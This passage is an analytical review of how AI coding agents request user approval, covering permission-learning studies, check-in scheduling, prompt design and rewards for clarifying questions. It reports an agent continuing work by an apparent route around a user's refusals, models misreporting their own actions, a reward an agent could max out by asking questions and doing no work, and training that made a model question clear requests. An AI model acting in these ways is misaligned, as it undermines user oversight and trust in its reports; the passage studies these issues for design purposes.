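Claude Code's "don't ask again" resembles ask-on-first-use, a rule Android has used since version 6.0. The phone prompts the user the first time an app requests a certain kind of data, then applies the same answer to all the app's later requests for it. Someone who lets an app see their location to find a nearby shop has also let it use their location for advertising.

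In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) measured how often a person's first answer to a permission request matches what they want later. They recorded the phone use of 131 people for an average of 32 days. Apps requested sensitive data about once every six seconds, far too often to ask the person each time, so about once a day the phone described a request that had just occurred and asked whether the person would have allowed it. People said they would have refused 60% of these requests.

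In a simulation based on participants' answers, ask-on-first-use matched their later wishes about 84% of the time. It matched 93% of answers from the 53% of participants who allowed or refused nearly everything, but only 64% from the rest, because their answers depended on circumstances such as whether the app was visible on the screen. Asking again whenever an app's visibility changed raised the average number of prompts from 12.3 to 15.8 without improving accuracy.

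The researchers then trained a classifier, a model that sorts requests into those to allow and those to refuse. It used the person's earlier answers, other people's answers and the circumstances of each request. After 12 prompts it was right 96.8% of the time, making about four-fifths fewer errors than ask-on-first-use. Without those prompts, it had only other people's answers to go on and was right 66.6% of the time, and it did little better than chance for people whose answers varied with circumstances.

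Wijesekera and colleagues considered wrongly granting access worse than wrongly refusing it, because the user can allow access later but can't take back data that an app has already seen. Ask-on-first-use wrongly granted access in 10% of decisions. An earlier version of the classifier, which needed twice as many prompts, did so in 4.2%. With a request every six seconds, even an error rate of 3.2% spread evenly over all requests would mean about 460 wrong decisions a day.

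### Predicting refusals in Chrome

Mistakes matter less if the user can easily reverse them. Websites often ask to send notifications, but Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021), in *Shhh...be Quiet!*, reported that Chrome users granted only 10% of these requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android. If a model on the user's device predicts that they are very unlikely to agree, Chrome now replaces the usual prompt with a small label in the address bar. The user can ignore the label or click it to grant the permission.

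*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model on over 20 million requests for notifications or location from desktop users. The model handled 43% of the notification requests and quieted nearly all of them. Users granted about 1% of the quieted requests, so its precision was 99%.

That figure overstates how good the predictions are. Judging by the 2021 grant rate, a model that always predicted refusal on desktop computers would have been right about 90% of the time. The figure also counts a prediction as correct when the user would have agreed but never noticed the label. When Harbach and colleagues surveyed people just after Chrome had quieted a request, 51% hadn't noticed the label and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request. Only 40% picked a useful first step for overriding Chrome's decision. Still, 84% found the quieting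 at least moderately helpful, and the usual result of an error is a missed notification.

To ask less often, an agent's software would mostly have to predict approvals, whereas Chrome predicts refusals. If Chrome is wrong, the website has to wait, but if the agent's software is wrong, the agent takes an action the user would have refused. Chrome's success is therefore weak evidence that predicting answers would be safe for agents.

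### Predicting approvals for agents

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to say which data it could share with which tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They then used a language model to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences.

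The model's predictions matched 85.1% of the answers. People had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a system that shared everything would have scored 69%. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the model scored 66.9%. Adding the person's answers about one to four tasks raised its score to 77.7%.

The model shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold, and 7.2% of the requests it approved were ones the person had refused. Under the earlier rule for when a prompt is worthwhile, if a prompt takes half a minute and the user would answer it correctly, sharing automatically is better only when a wrong disclosure would lose the user less than about seven minutes (0.5 ÷ 0.072). For a user with a 17% catch rate, the limit rises to about 41 minutes. The loss from wrongly sharing a film preference is well below either limit, but the loss from wrongly sharing a bank password isn't.

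Accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data. The model predicted every answer about fitness goals correctly but only 59% of those about payment details, mostly because it withheld details that people were willing to share. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only the most confident predictions were counted, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

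The test also left out every "yes" or "no" after which the person wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Only about 45% of answers about data the assistant needed were meant to last. The model's accuracy therefore applies only to requests on which people had made up their minds, whereas most of the rules in Yan's experiment left the decision open.

A model can correctly predict what a user would allow and still make a bad decision. Wu and colleagues deliberately included requests for data that the task didn't need, and 97% of participants shared such data at least once. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would have shared it too.

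*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns how often a particular developer wants it to check in. Each approval or denial updates a formula that scores proposed actions on 13 features, including the size of a change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved similar ones. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary, and those below 0.20 needed approval.

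The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 edits with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Another language model judged that the cautious developer would want to see four of the edits. Hedwig asked about those four and two others, while Claude Code, given the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two. The permissive developer didn't need to see any, but Hedwig still asked about four and Claude Code about none. The researchers ran the test only once and without real users, so it shows that Hedwig can adapt to different histories of approval but doesn't show that it adapts well to people.

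### Learning from habitual approvals

Hedwig also infers that developers want fewer check-ins if they approve at least 90% of actions. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of prompts overall, so many of them would meet this threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn against this inference because repeated approvals can come from fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference. Approvals given out of habit could then lead the system to allow more actions without asking.

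Suppose the software stops asking about a kind of action after 20 approvals in a row, and 10% of such actions are unwanted. A user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 20 in a row only 12% of the time. A user who caught 17% of the unwanted actions would do so 71% of the time, and one who approved everything would always do so. So the software would give agents the most freedom where users check them least.

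Such an error is hard to correct because once the software stops asking, the user has no chance to refuse, and no new answer contradicts the old ones. Asking repeatedly about the same kind of request helped Wijesekera and colleagues' classifier, but they warned that it might habituate users and make their answers less reliable. Developers face a related problem when they use approvals to train the agent's own model.

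Chrome could have a similar problem in the opposite direction, because someone who refuses a few requests might then see only quiet labels and never get another clear chance to agree. To prevent this, Chrome learns only from a user's answers to full prompts in the past 28 days, and it stops using the model if the user has seen fewer than four full prompts in that time. It also shows the full prompt for 15% to 30% of requests, even when the model would have quieted them all.

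### Limits on what the software learns

An agent's saved permissions should expire. Android Authority reports that Chrome already revokes notification permissions for sites the user hasn't engaged with recently. Letting permissions expire after a period without use seems better than setting a fixed date, because it removes forgotten permissions without repeatedly asking about ones the user relies on. Neither approach helps much if the user renews permissions out of habit.

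Permissions should also be narrow. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could propose a rule for that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. But the Android results show that narrower rules can add prompts without matching people's wishes any better, so it makes sense to set a rule's limits where the possible loss changes, such as at a new recipient or a larger payment.

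Software should not learn from an approval that comes too fast for the user to have read the prompt. At about four words a second, a 20-word prompt takes five seconds to read, so an approval after one second is almost no evidence of what the user wants. The action can still run, but the approval shouldn't count towards a new permission. Fast refusals can count, since learning from them only makes the agent more cautious. A slow approval doesn't prove that anyone read the prompt, because the user may have been away from the desk.

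| Safeguard | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Expiry of old answers and unused permissions | Chrome uses both, but Harbach and colleagues didn't compare results with and without the 28-day limit. Untested in the agent studies above |
| Narrower permissions | In the Android simulation, asking again when an app's visibility changed didn't improve accuracy. Yan's proposal for agents is untested |
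| Ignoring approvals given too fast | Untested in all of these studies |
| Full prompts for a random share of requests | Chrome uses this, again without a published comparison. Untested in the agent studies |
| Acting only on confident predictions | Wu and colleagues tested this on recorded answers. It raised accuracy from 85.1% to 94.4% but left about three-quarters of requests to the user |

Some permissions shouldn't depend on learning. In Hedwig, a developer can forbid any change to the production settings folder, and the program enforces that limit no matter how many other actions the developer approves. The developer can also withdraw trust from one topic, such as changes to a public interface, without erasing what Hedwig has learned about other topics.

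## Choosing when to ask and what to show

Sandboxes, automatic reviewers and standing rules can settle most requests, but some still need the user. How well the user answers those depends partly on when the agent asks and what it shows.

### Before, during or after the work

An agent can ask its user to approve a plan, check in at chosen points, ask about each action, or present the finished work for review.

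| When the user reviews | What they can judge | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts (a plan) | Whether the agent has understood the goal | Details that don't exist yet |
| At check-ins | The last few steps and the result so far | Harm that is already done |
| Before each action (a permission prompt) | One action and its likely effects | What the actions add up to |
| At the end | The finished result | Harm that is already done, and early mistakes buried under later work |

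Only plans and permission prompts let the user stop an action before it happens. Check-ins and final reviews reveal mistakes afterwards, so they can't replace a prompt before a risky, irreversible action.

Many developers combine these methods. Of the 107 practitioners who answered this part of Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% step in while the agent works, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits beforehand, and 30.8% review changes step by step. But 40.2% also let the agent run with little monitoring.

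Misunderstandings take the least effort to correct when an agent presents its plan, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents confirm a task's goal and scope before starting, because developers step in most often when an agent has misunderstood what they want.

### How often to check in

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants mostly checked the work only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked. They didn't like the idea of checking every step either, and one said they would "rather do it myself".

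After seeing that a result was wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

The researchers built a model that schedules check-ins to keep the user's total time as short as possible. Let *a* be the chance that the agent gets a step right, *C* the time to confirm the work at a check-in, *D* the time to inspect one step for a mistake, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo a step. If these are the same for every step, the expected time for a check-in after *n* steps is

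*C* + Σ<sub>*m*=1…*n*</sub> *a*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(1 − *a*) × [*mD* + (*n* − *m* + 1)*R*],

plus the expected time for the rest of the task. The term *a*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(1 − *a*) is the chance that step *m* is the first mistake. The bracket adds the time to inspect the steps up to the mistake and the time to redo everything from there to the check-in. The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the best schedule. It can leave out the time spent explaining the correction, which is the same whenever the user finds the mistake.

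One of the paper's simulations uses a 12-step task in which confirming takes ten seconds, inspecting a step takes three, and redoing a step takes ten. The table compares a single check at the end with a schedule that adds check-ins after steps 4 and 8. It leaves out the final check, which both schedules need.

| First mistake | Check only at the end | Extra check-ins after steps 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
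| Step 2 | 116 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Step 11 | 53 seconds | 49 seconds |
| None | 0 seconds | 20 seconds |

An early check-in saves a lot of time if the agent goes wrong near the start, because it hasn't yet built much on the mistake. If nothing goes wrong, the check-in is wasted.

To test the model, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished in 229 seconds on average with the model's check-ins, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The check-ins cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, since there were fewer steps to think about. Thirty-nine participants preferred the check-ins, and seven preferred to check only at the end.

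The 13.54% figure is probably too high for a reliable agent. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, and the comparison used only those six. In a task that goes well, check-ins only add time. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would start confirming by habit.

The model assumes that users notice every mistake at a check-in, which makes check-ins look more useful than they are. In the earlier study, participants missed an existing mistake in five of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent never corrects its own mistakes, which makes check-ins look more necessary than they are. A coding agent that can run tests often does correct its own mistakes.

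The number of check-ins a task needs depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step task, the model scheduled a check-in after nearly every step when accuracy per step was 70% or lower. The number fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. But even an accurate agent is more likely to fail on a longer task. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent gets all 16 steps right 85% of the time, but gets all the steps of a 100-step task right only 37% of the time.

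A company can get most of the benefit without reproducing the model. When the researchers placed about the right number of check-ins at random, the best schedules took only slightly longer than the model's. Placement matters more when some steps are less reliable than others. In a simulation with four error-prone steps in the middle, the model put more check-ins there. Users' intuitions are a poor guide to where those steps are. Many participants thought shopping was too trivial to need checks, although agents often failed at it.

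### How long an answer stays useful

A check-in can reveal that the agent lacks information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They removed a detail from each task's instructions, then gave it to the agent after it had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The agent couldn't ask for the detail, so its skill at asking didn't affect the measurement.

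The table covers two kinds of missing information: the task's goal and its input (the data or source to use). It shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Known from the start | Given at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks using online tools | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Goal, code repairs | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
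| Input, short tasks using online tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Input, code repairs | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal barely helped by the halfway point. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so an answer 10% of the way through arrived after the first or second action. The agent therefore had to clarify the goal before it began or almost immediately afterwards.

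In the code repairs, even an answer 90% of the way through left the agent much more likely to succeed than no answer, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In the tool tasks, agents did succeed less often with a late answer about input than with no answer, but that comparison rests on 28 pairs of tasks and models and could be due to chance. In a third set of tasks, based on office work, timing made little difference, partly because the agents usually failed even with full instructions.

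An agent should therefore ask about the goal first, but a late question can still be worth asking. When the models could choose when to ask in the office tasks, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

These were clarifying questions. A permission prompt must come before the action, but the agent can often foresee the action and ask sooner. If a plan requires a new software package, the user can approve the package along with the plan.

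In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before the agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when the instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money were more likely to want a check-in when use exceeded expectations (63%, compared with 20% of the others).

### Waiting for a break in the user's work

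Even a useful question can come at a bad moment. In *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004), 16 students edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications while full-screen news alerts interrupted them. Twenty-five people had divided recordings of these tasks into steps, which showed where most people saw one step end and the next begin. Some alerts came at these breaks, such as just after a student had corrected a spelling mistake, and others came in the middle of a step, such as while a student was typing.

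Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when alerts came at the worst moments than when they came at breaks. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them, although the researchers measured the return only to the nearest second. Some of the annoyance came from an extreme case in which the alert covered a playing video. Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that breaks should be better moments because finishing one task frees mental resources before the next one begins to use them.

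An agent's software tracks when the agent finishes a step but usually not when the user does. If the user has switched to other work, the agent may finish while the user is mid-sentence. The software could hold a non-urgent request until the user looks at the agent again or stops typing. A time limit would keep the request from waiting indefinitely, and requests about something already going wrong should appear at once.

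### Batching requests and working while waiting

Holding requests also lets the software combine them. In the earlier example, answering a prompt took 20 seconds and getting back to work took two minutes. Three separate prompts would take seven minutes, while a batch of three would take three minutes.

An agent should batch requests if the user can judge each one without knowing the outcome of the others, and if the agent has useful work to do until the batch is ready. An agent updating a website could batch its requests to install a package, contact a new web address and edit a shared settings file. It shouldn't batch a request to move customer records with one to delete the originals, because the user can't judge the deletion until the move has succeeded.

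Each request in a batch needs its own answer, because an "approve all" button would make it easy to approve a harmful action along with the harmless ones. Users can also give a long list as little attention as a long series of prompts, so the most serious request should come first or appear alone.

While it waits for approval, the agent can do any work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also work ahead as if the user had agreed, as long as it does so in a separate copy that the software can throw away. If users approve 97% of such requests, working ahead for ten minutes wastes only 18 seconds of the agent's time on average. The agent must still not take the action itself until the user approves it. A user who sees that the next stage is finished may feel pressure to approve, so the prompt shouldn't use the finished work as an argument for approval.

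### What a redesign can change

Google's redesign of Chrome's certificate warning shows how much the appearance of a request can matter. The old warning had the heading "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and a technical explanation. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015) changed the heading to "Your connection is not private" and added that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details.

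They also changed the layout to favour the safe choice. A bright blue button took the user away from the site, while the link to continue was plain gray text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". To separate the effects of wording and layout, they showed four versions to users of pre-release Chrome, each more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Layout | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
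| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone barely changed what people did and only slightly improved their understanding. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the text of several warnings and asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. With the old text, 37.7% correctly answered that a hacker might read their email, rather than that their computer might get malware. That rose to 49.2% with the new text, but guessing would have scored 50%. Asked which information was at risk on Facebook, about three-quarters chose "all of the above" with either text.

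After Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% around the end of the year. But most users saw at most one of these warnings a month, or about four over that period. A coding agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes.

Using the same layout for an agent's prompts, with "no" as the bright button, makes sense only when the software has a specific reason to suspect danger. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so their results show that people turned back more often, but not that they judged better. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, two of them harmful, suppose the change made users refuse an extra 27% of all requests, harmful or not. On average, it would stop about 0.5 more harmful actions and block about 270 more harmless ones.

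Other designs try to make people look at the important part of a request before they answer. Felt and colleagues cite work by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who added small hurdles to software installation dialogs and found that people made better decisions about what to install. In browsers, hurdles such as an extra click raised the share of warnings that people heeded by 2% to 15%. Hurdles may work partly because they keep the user looking at the request slightly longer. If the hurdle is the same every time, though, people can start clearing it out of habit.

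In the app-store experiment, changing a request's appearance slowed the fall in the catch rate over three weeks but didn't stop it. A change in appearance can be more useful if it has a meaning. For example, if only irreversible actions produce a red prompt, red can serve as a warning, as long as red prompts remain rare.

### Requests that users can't approve by reflex

Number matching does more than slow the user down, because the user can't approve the request without information from somewhere else. Many companies protect logins with a phone app that asks the employee to approve each attempt. When the app needed only a tap, attackers got in by sending requests until a tired employee approved one. With number matching, the login screen displays a number that the employee must enter in the app. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve it by reflex. An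 attacker can still contact the employee and pass on the number, but sending repeated requests is no longer enough.

Number matching doesn't transfer directly to agents. It confirms that the person approving a login also started it, but an agent's user is already known to have started the agent. Asking the user to type a folder's name displayed in the prompt makes them read the name, but they can do so without thinking about whether the folder should be deleted.

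A closer equivalent would ask for something the user knows and the prompt doesn't show. Before a purchase, the software could ask how much the user expects to pay and who the seller is, then compare the answers with the order. If the agent has chosen the wrong ticket, the amounts probably won't match, and the software can stop the payment even if the user wasn't watching closely.

A matching question takes longer to answer than clicking "yes", so it suits only a few actions. In the earlier table, a purchase had a 4% chance of being unwanted and a loss of 200 minutes if it was. With an ordinary prompt that caught 17% of unwanted purchases, the average time lost was 7.1 minutes. If the matching question took one minute and caught 70% of them, the average would be 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 minutes. But if the user had just specified the purchase and the chance of a mistake was only 0.1%, the average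 would be over a minute with the question and 12 seconds without it. The 70% is invented, and a company would need a seeded test to find the real figure.

### What developers want to see

Developers say they look for signs of danger and for requests that don't fit the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. When they read a request, 31.8% look at the file it names and 25.2% at the command or title. Putting the affected files at the top of the prompt would suit how these developers already read.

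Developers also want to see what an action will do, not just the command that runs it. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give an agent more freedom. Of the 175 responses they coded, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, 34% mentioned limits on the agent, and 19% mentioned ways to limit or undo damage. The researchers suggest showing which files or resources an action will touch and what will change. They hypothesize that such previews lead to better decisions, but note that previews might only make people more confident.

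*Are We There Yet?* (2026) reports similar requests from blind people who tried agents that operate a computer. They wanted the agent to explain what it planned to do, confirm its assumptions before important steps, and help them identify what an action had changed. A prompt that relies on a screenshot would be little use to them, so a preview needs to describe the effects in words.

Whether an action can be undone also affects users' decisions. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one developer who relies on backups and version history to recover from an agent's mistakes. They recommend that a prompt show whether the user can undo the action and how, with stronger warnings when they can't. Without this information, a prompt to delete a temporary file can look the same as one to delete the only copy of a document.

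A single "no" button doesn't let users say how much they are refusing. One interview participant refused several requests from Codex while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking but carried on with the work. The participant believed it had found a way round the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected them. The agent may have found an acceptable alternative, which is often what a user wants after refusing. But someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean either "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

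### Rewriting a prompt line by line

Suppose a developer tells an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent proposes deleting two branches from the team's shared server. The table shows a poor prompt for this action and a better one.

| Part | Poor prompt | Better prompt | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Run this command? | Delete two branches from the shared server? | The effect comes first |
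| Link to the task | Clean up branches | You asked to clean up old branches but didn't mention the shared server. | The user can see where the action may go too far |
| Effects | None shown | `login-fix`: already merged, no work lost. `checkout-v2`: 14 changes by Priya, not merged. | The two deletions have very different consequences |
| Reversibility | None shown | No backup exists. Save one first? | The user can reduce the loss |
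| Command | `git push origin --delete login-fix checkout-v2` | The same command, below the effects | Experts can still check it |
| Ways to approve | Yes / Yes, and don't ask again | Delete `login-fix` only / Delete both | The user can approve part of the action without granting a lasting permission |
| Ways to refuse | No | Not these branches / Change nothing on the shared server during this task | The user can refuse one action or the whole approach |

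The better prompt takes about 15 seconds to read, which is too long for an action that someone must approve every few minutes. It is worth that time only for the few actions the user should be asked about. In this example, the software could also simplify the prompt by saving a backup automatically and deleting only the merged branch.

The program running the model should determine an action's effects itself, for example by checking the server for unmerged work, because a model can misreport its own actions. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed a hotel stay as starting on 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July. If the program can't work out the effects, as with a long script, it should label them as unknown in the prompt. It could also run the script on a separate copy of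 the files first and list what changed.

The program must also enforce the last choice in the table, not just relay it to the agent as an instruction. If the program blocks the agent from changing the server for the rest of the task, the refusal applies no matter which command the agent tries next.

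## Rewarding an agent for asking when it should

Software can force an agent to show a permission prompt, but the model decides whether to ask a clarifying question. How well it decides depends largely on its training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the task succeeds, a lucky guess scores as high as asking the user and getting the answer. Many tasks also come with complete instructions and nobody to answer questions, so asking wastes a step. Even when someone can answer, training strengthens only behaviour that the model tries, so a model that never asks can't learn that asking helps.

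In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model to answer questions about financial tables. Some of the questions were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify a year. The model could ask a simulated user what a question meant, but before reinforcement learning it never did. When it was rewarded only for the quality of its final answer, it learned to ask about 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. Adding two rewards for asking raised this to 87.3%.

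### Finding gaps in the instructions

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask when they should. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half involving database queries. Each task is missing three to five details. One, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies a missing detail if the question targets it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

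Most gaps appear only after work begins. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request.

Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks when they were given all the missing details, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The drop is steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with an independent 60% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only 13% of attempts.

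HiL-Bench therefore also scores the questions themselves. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that those questions resolve. The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The table shows results on both kinds of tasks for the original four models and two later ones.

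| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (later) | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 (later) | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The two older GPT models averaged fewer than two questions per task and missed most of the gaps. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them targeted a gap.

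Scale Labs, run by the company that built the benchmark, lists much higher scores for newer models: 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. All three are more than ten points above the table's best figures for either tasks solved or Ask-F1, so the results from early 2026 no longer describe the best models.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Both versions asked better questions and solved more tasks. Each also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, but by less.

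The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general ability to recognise when it needs help. It may instead have learned something about the test, because every task contained at least three gaps and offered the same way to ask about them. Testing the trained model on complete instructions, where it should ask nothing, would help distinguish these explanations.

### When asking earns more than staying silent

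When an agent is rewarded for asking, a question earns more on average than staying silent only if it is likely enough to be useful. The minimum probability is the break-even point, which we can calculate for the HiL-Bench training reward and three others.

In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method they call CIGAsk to train a simulated household robot to decide whether to ask people what they wanted before helping them. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built AskBench by removing important details from exam-style questions, and trained a model to ask for the missing details.

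| Reward | When asking pays |
|---|---|
| HiL-Bench, reward for each question alone | The question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap |
| HiL-Bench, including the reward for coverage, with four gaps | The chance is above about 15% |
| PACT, with a charge of 0.1 per question | There is more than a 37% chance that the robot needs to ask |
| CIGAsk, bonus for ambiguity alone | There is more than a 33% chance that the request is ambiguous |
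| AskBench, while gathering information | Always |

HiL-Bench gives a reward of 0.3 for a question that targets a new gap and a penalty of 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap. If *h* is the chance that a question targets a new gap, asking has a positive expected reward when 0.3*h* − 0.1(1 − *h*) > 0, or when *h* exceeds 25%. At the end of the task, the agent also receives a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it found. With four gaps, each discovery adds 0.25, so a successful question is worth 0.55 in total and *h* only needs to exceed 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%.

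This reward is meant to improve Ask-F1, but the two can rank agents differently. Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that finds all four with ten questions earns 1.6 in training and has an Ask-F1 of 57%. An agent that asks only two questions, each of which finds a gap, earns 1.1 but has a higher Ask-F1 of 67%. The training reward therefore encourages more questions than Ask-F1 does. The published formula also gives no reward for completing the task, so an agent could earn the maximum reward by asking good questions and then doing no work.

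PACT's reward depends on whether the robot needed to ask. Here *c* is the charge for a question.

| | The robot needed to ask | It didn't need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| It asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| It stays silent | −1 | 1 |

If *n* is the chance that the robot needs to ask, its average reward is *n* − *c* if it asks and 1 − 2*n* if it stays silent. Asking therefore gives the higher average reward when *n* is greater than (1 + *c*) ÷ 3.

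He and colleagues write that this reward "mildly penalizes unnecessary interruptions". But when the robot doesn't need to ask, it gets 1 for staying silent and −*c* for asking, so asking lowers its reward by 1 + *c*. If *c* is 0.1, an unnecessary question loses the robot 1.1 points, compared with 1.9 for failing to ask a necessary one. Even if *c* were 0, the robot should ask only when the chance that it needs to is above one in three.

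The penalty is so large because the robot gets no credit for helping correctly after an unnecessary question. If it earned 1 − *c* whenever it asked and then helped correctly, the break-even point would be *c* ÷ 2, or 5% with the same charge. Developers can use this change to make an agent check more often without lowering the charge.

The trained robot asked selectively. It often asked more questions at first and fewer as it gained experience with people's routines. It also achieved high accuracy with fewer questions than a model trained only on examples of when to ask.

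CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request. It deducts 0.3 when the model asks about a clear request or doesn't ask about an ambiguous one, and it is zero when the model answers a clear request without asking. If *n* is now the chance that the request is ambiguous, the average bonus is 0.6*n* − 0.3 for asking and −0.3*n* for not asking. Asking gives the higher average when *n* is above one in three, and changing the size of the bonus doesn't change that threshold. The method's other rewards can make asking the better choice at a lower *n*.

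AskBench's reward has no such break-even point. While the model should be gathering information, it loses 2.0 points for answering, even correctly, and only 0.8 for asking a question that targets none of the missing details. A pointless question therefore always scores better than an answer at this stage. The model gains 0.8 for a question that targets some of the missing details and 1.0 for one that covers them all. On the last turn, it gains 1.0 for a correct answer, loses 1.0 for a wrong one, and loses 2.0 for asking another question.

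Training with this reward raised the model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of conversations in which it obtained every missing detail before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. But the model also became more likely to question clear requests. In a separate test, the original model answered every clear request directly, while the trained model did so 62.5% of the time. Another version, trained to correct false claims in a user's question, answered 50% directly. These rates are all multiples of one-eighth, so the test probably included only about eight clear requests. We would still expect this result from the reward. Zhao and colleagues call the tendency a cautious bias that developers can adjust.

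### Paying for useful questions

An agent can ask at the right time and still learn nothing if its question is too vague. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user wants an operating loss figure from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. The user only restates the request when the agent asks "Could you provide more context?" but gives the year when it asks "Which period are you asking about?"

CIGAsk's other reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, within set limits. It is zero if the reply doesn't change the probability, and 0.3 × ln(4), or about 0.42, if the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%.

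Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed. They measured answer quality as the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rewards added to answer quality | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity bonus and information gain | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
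| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

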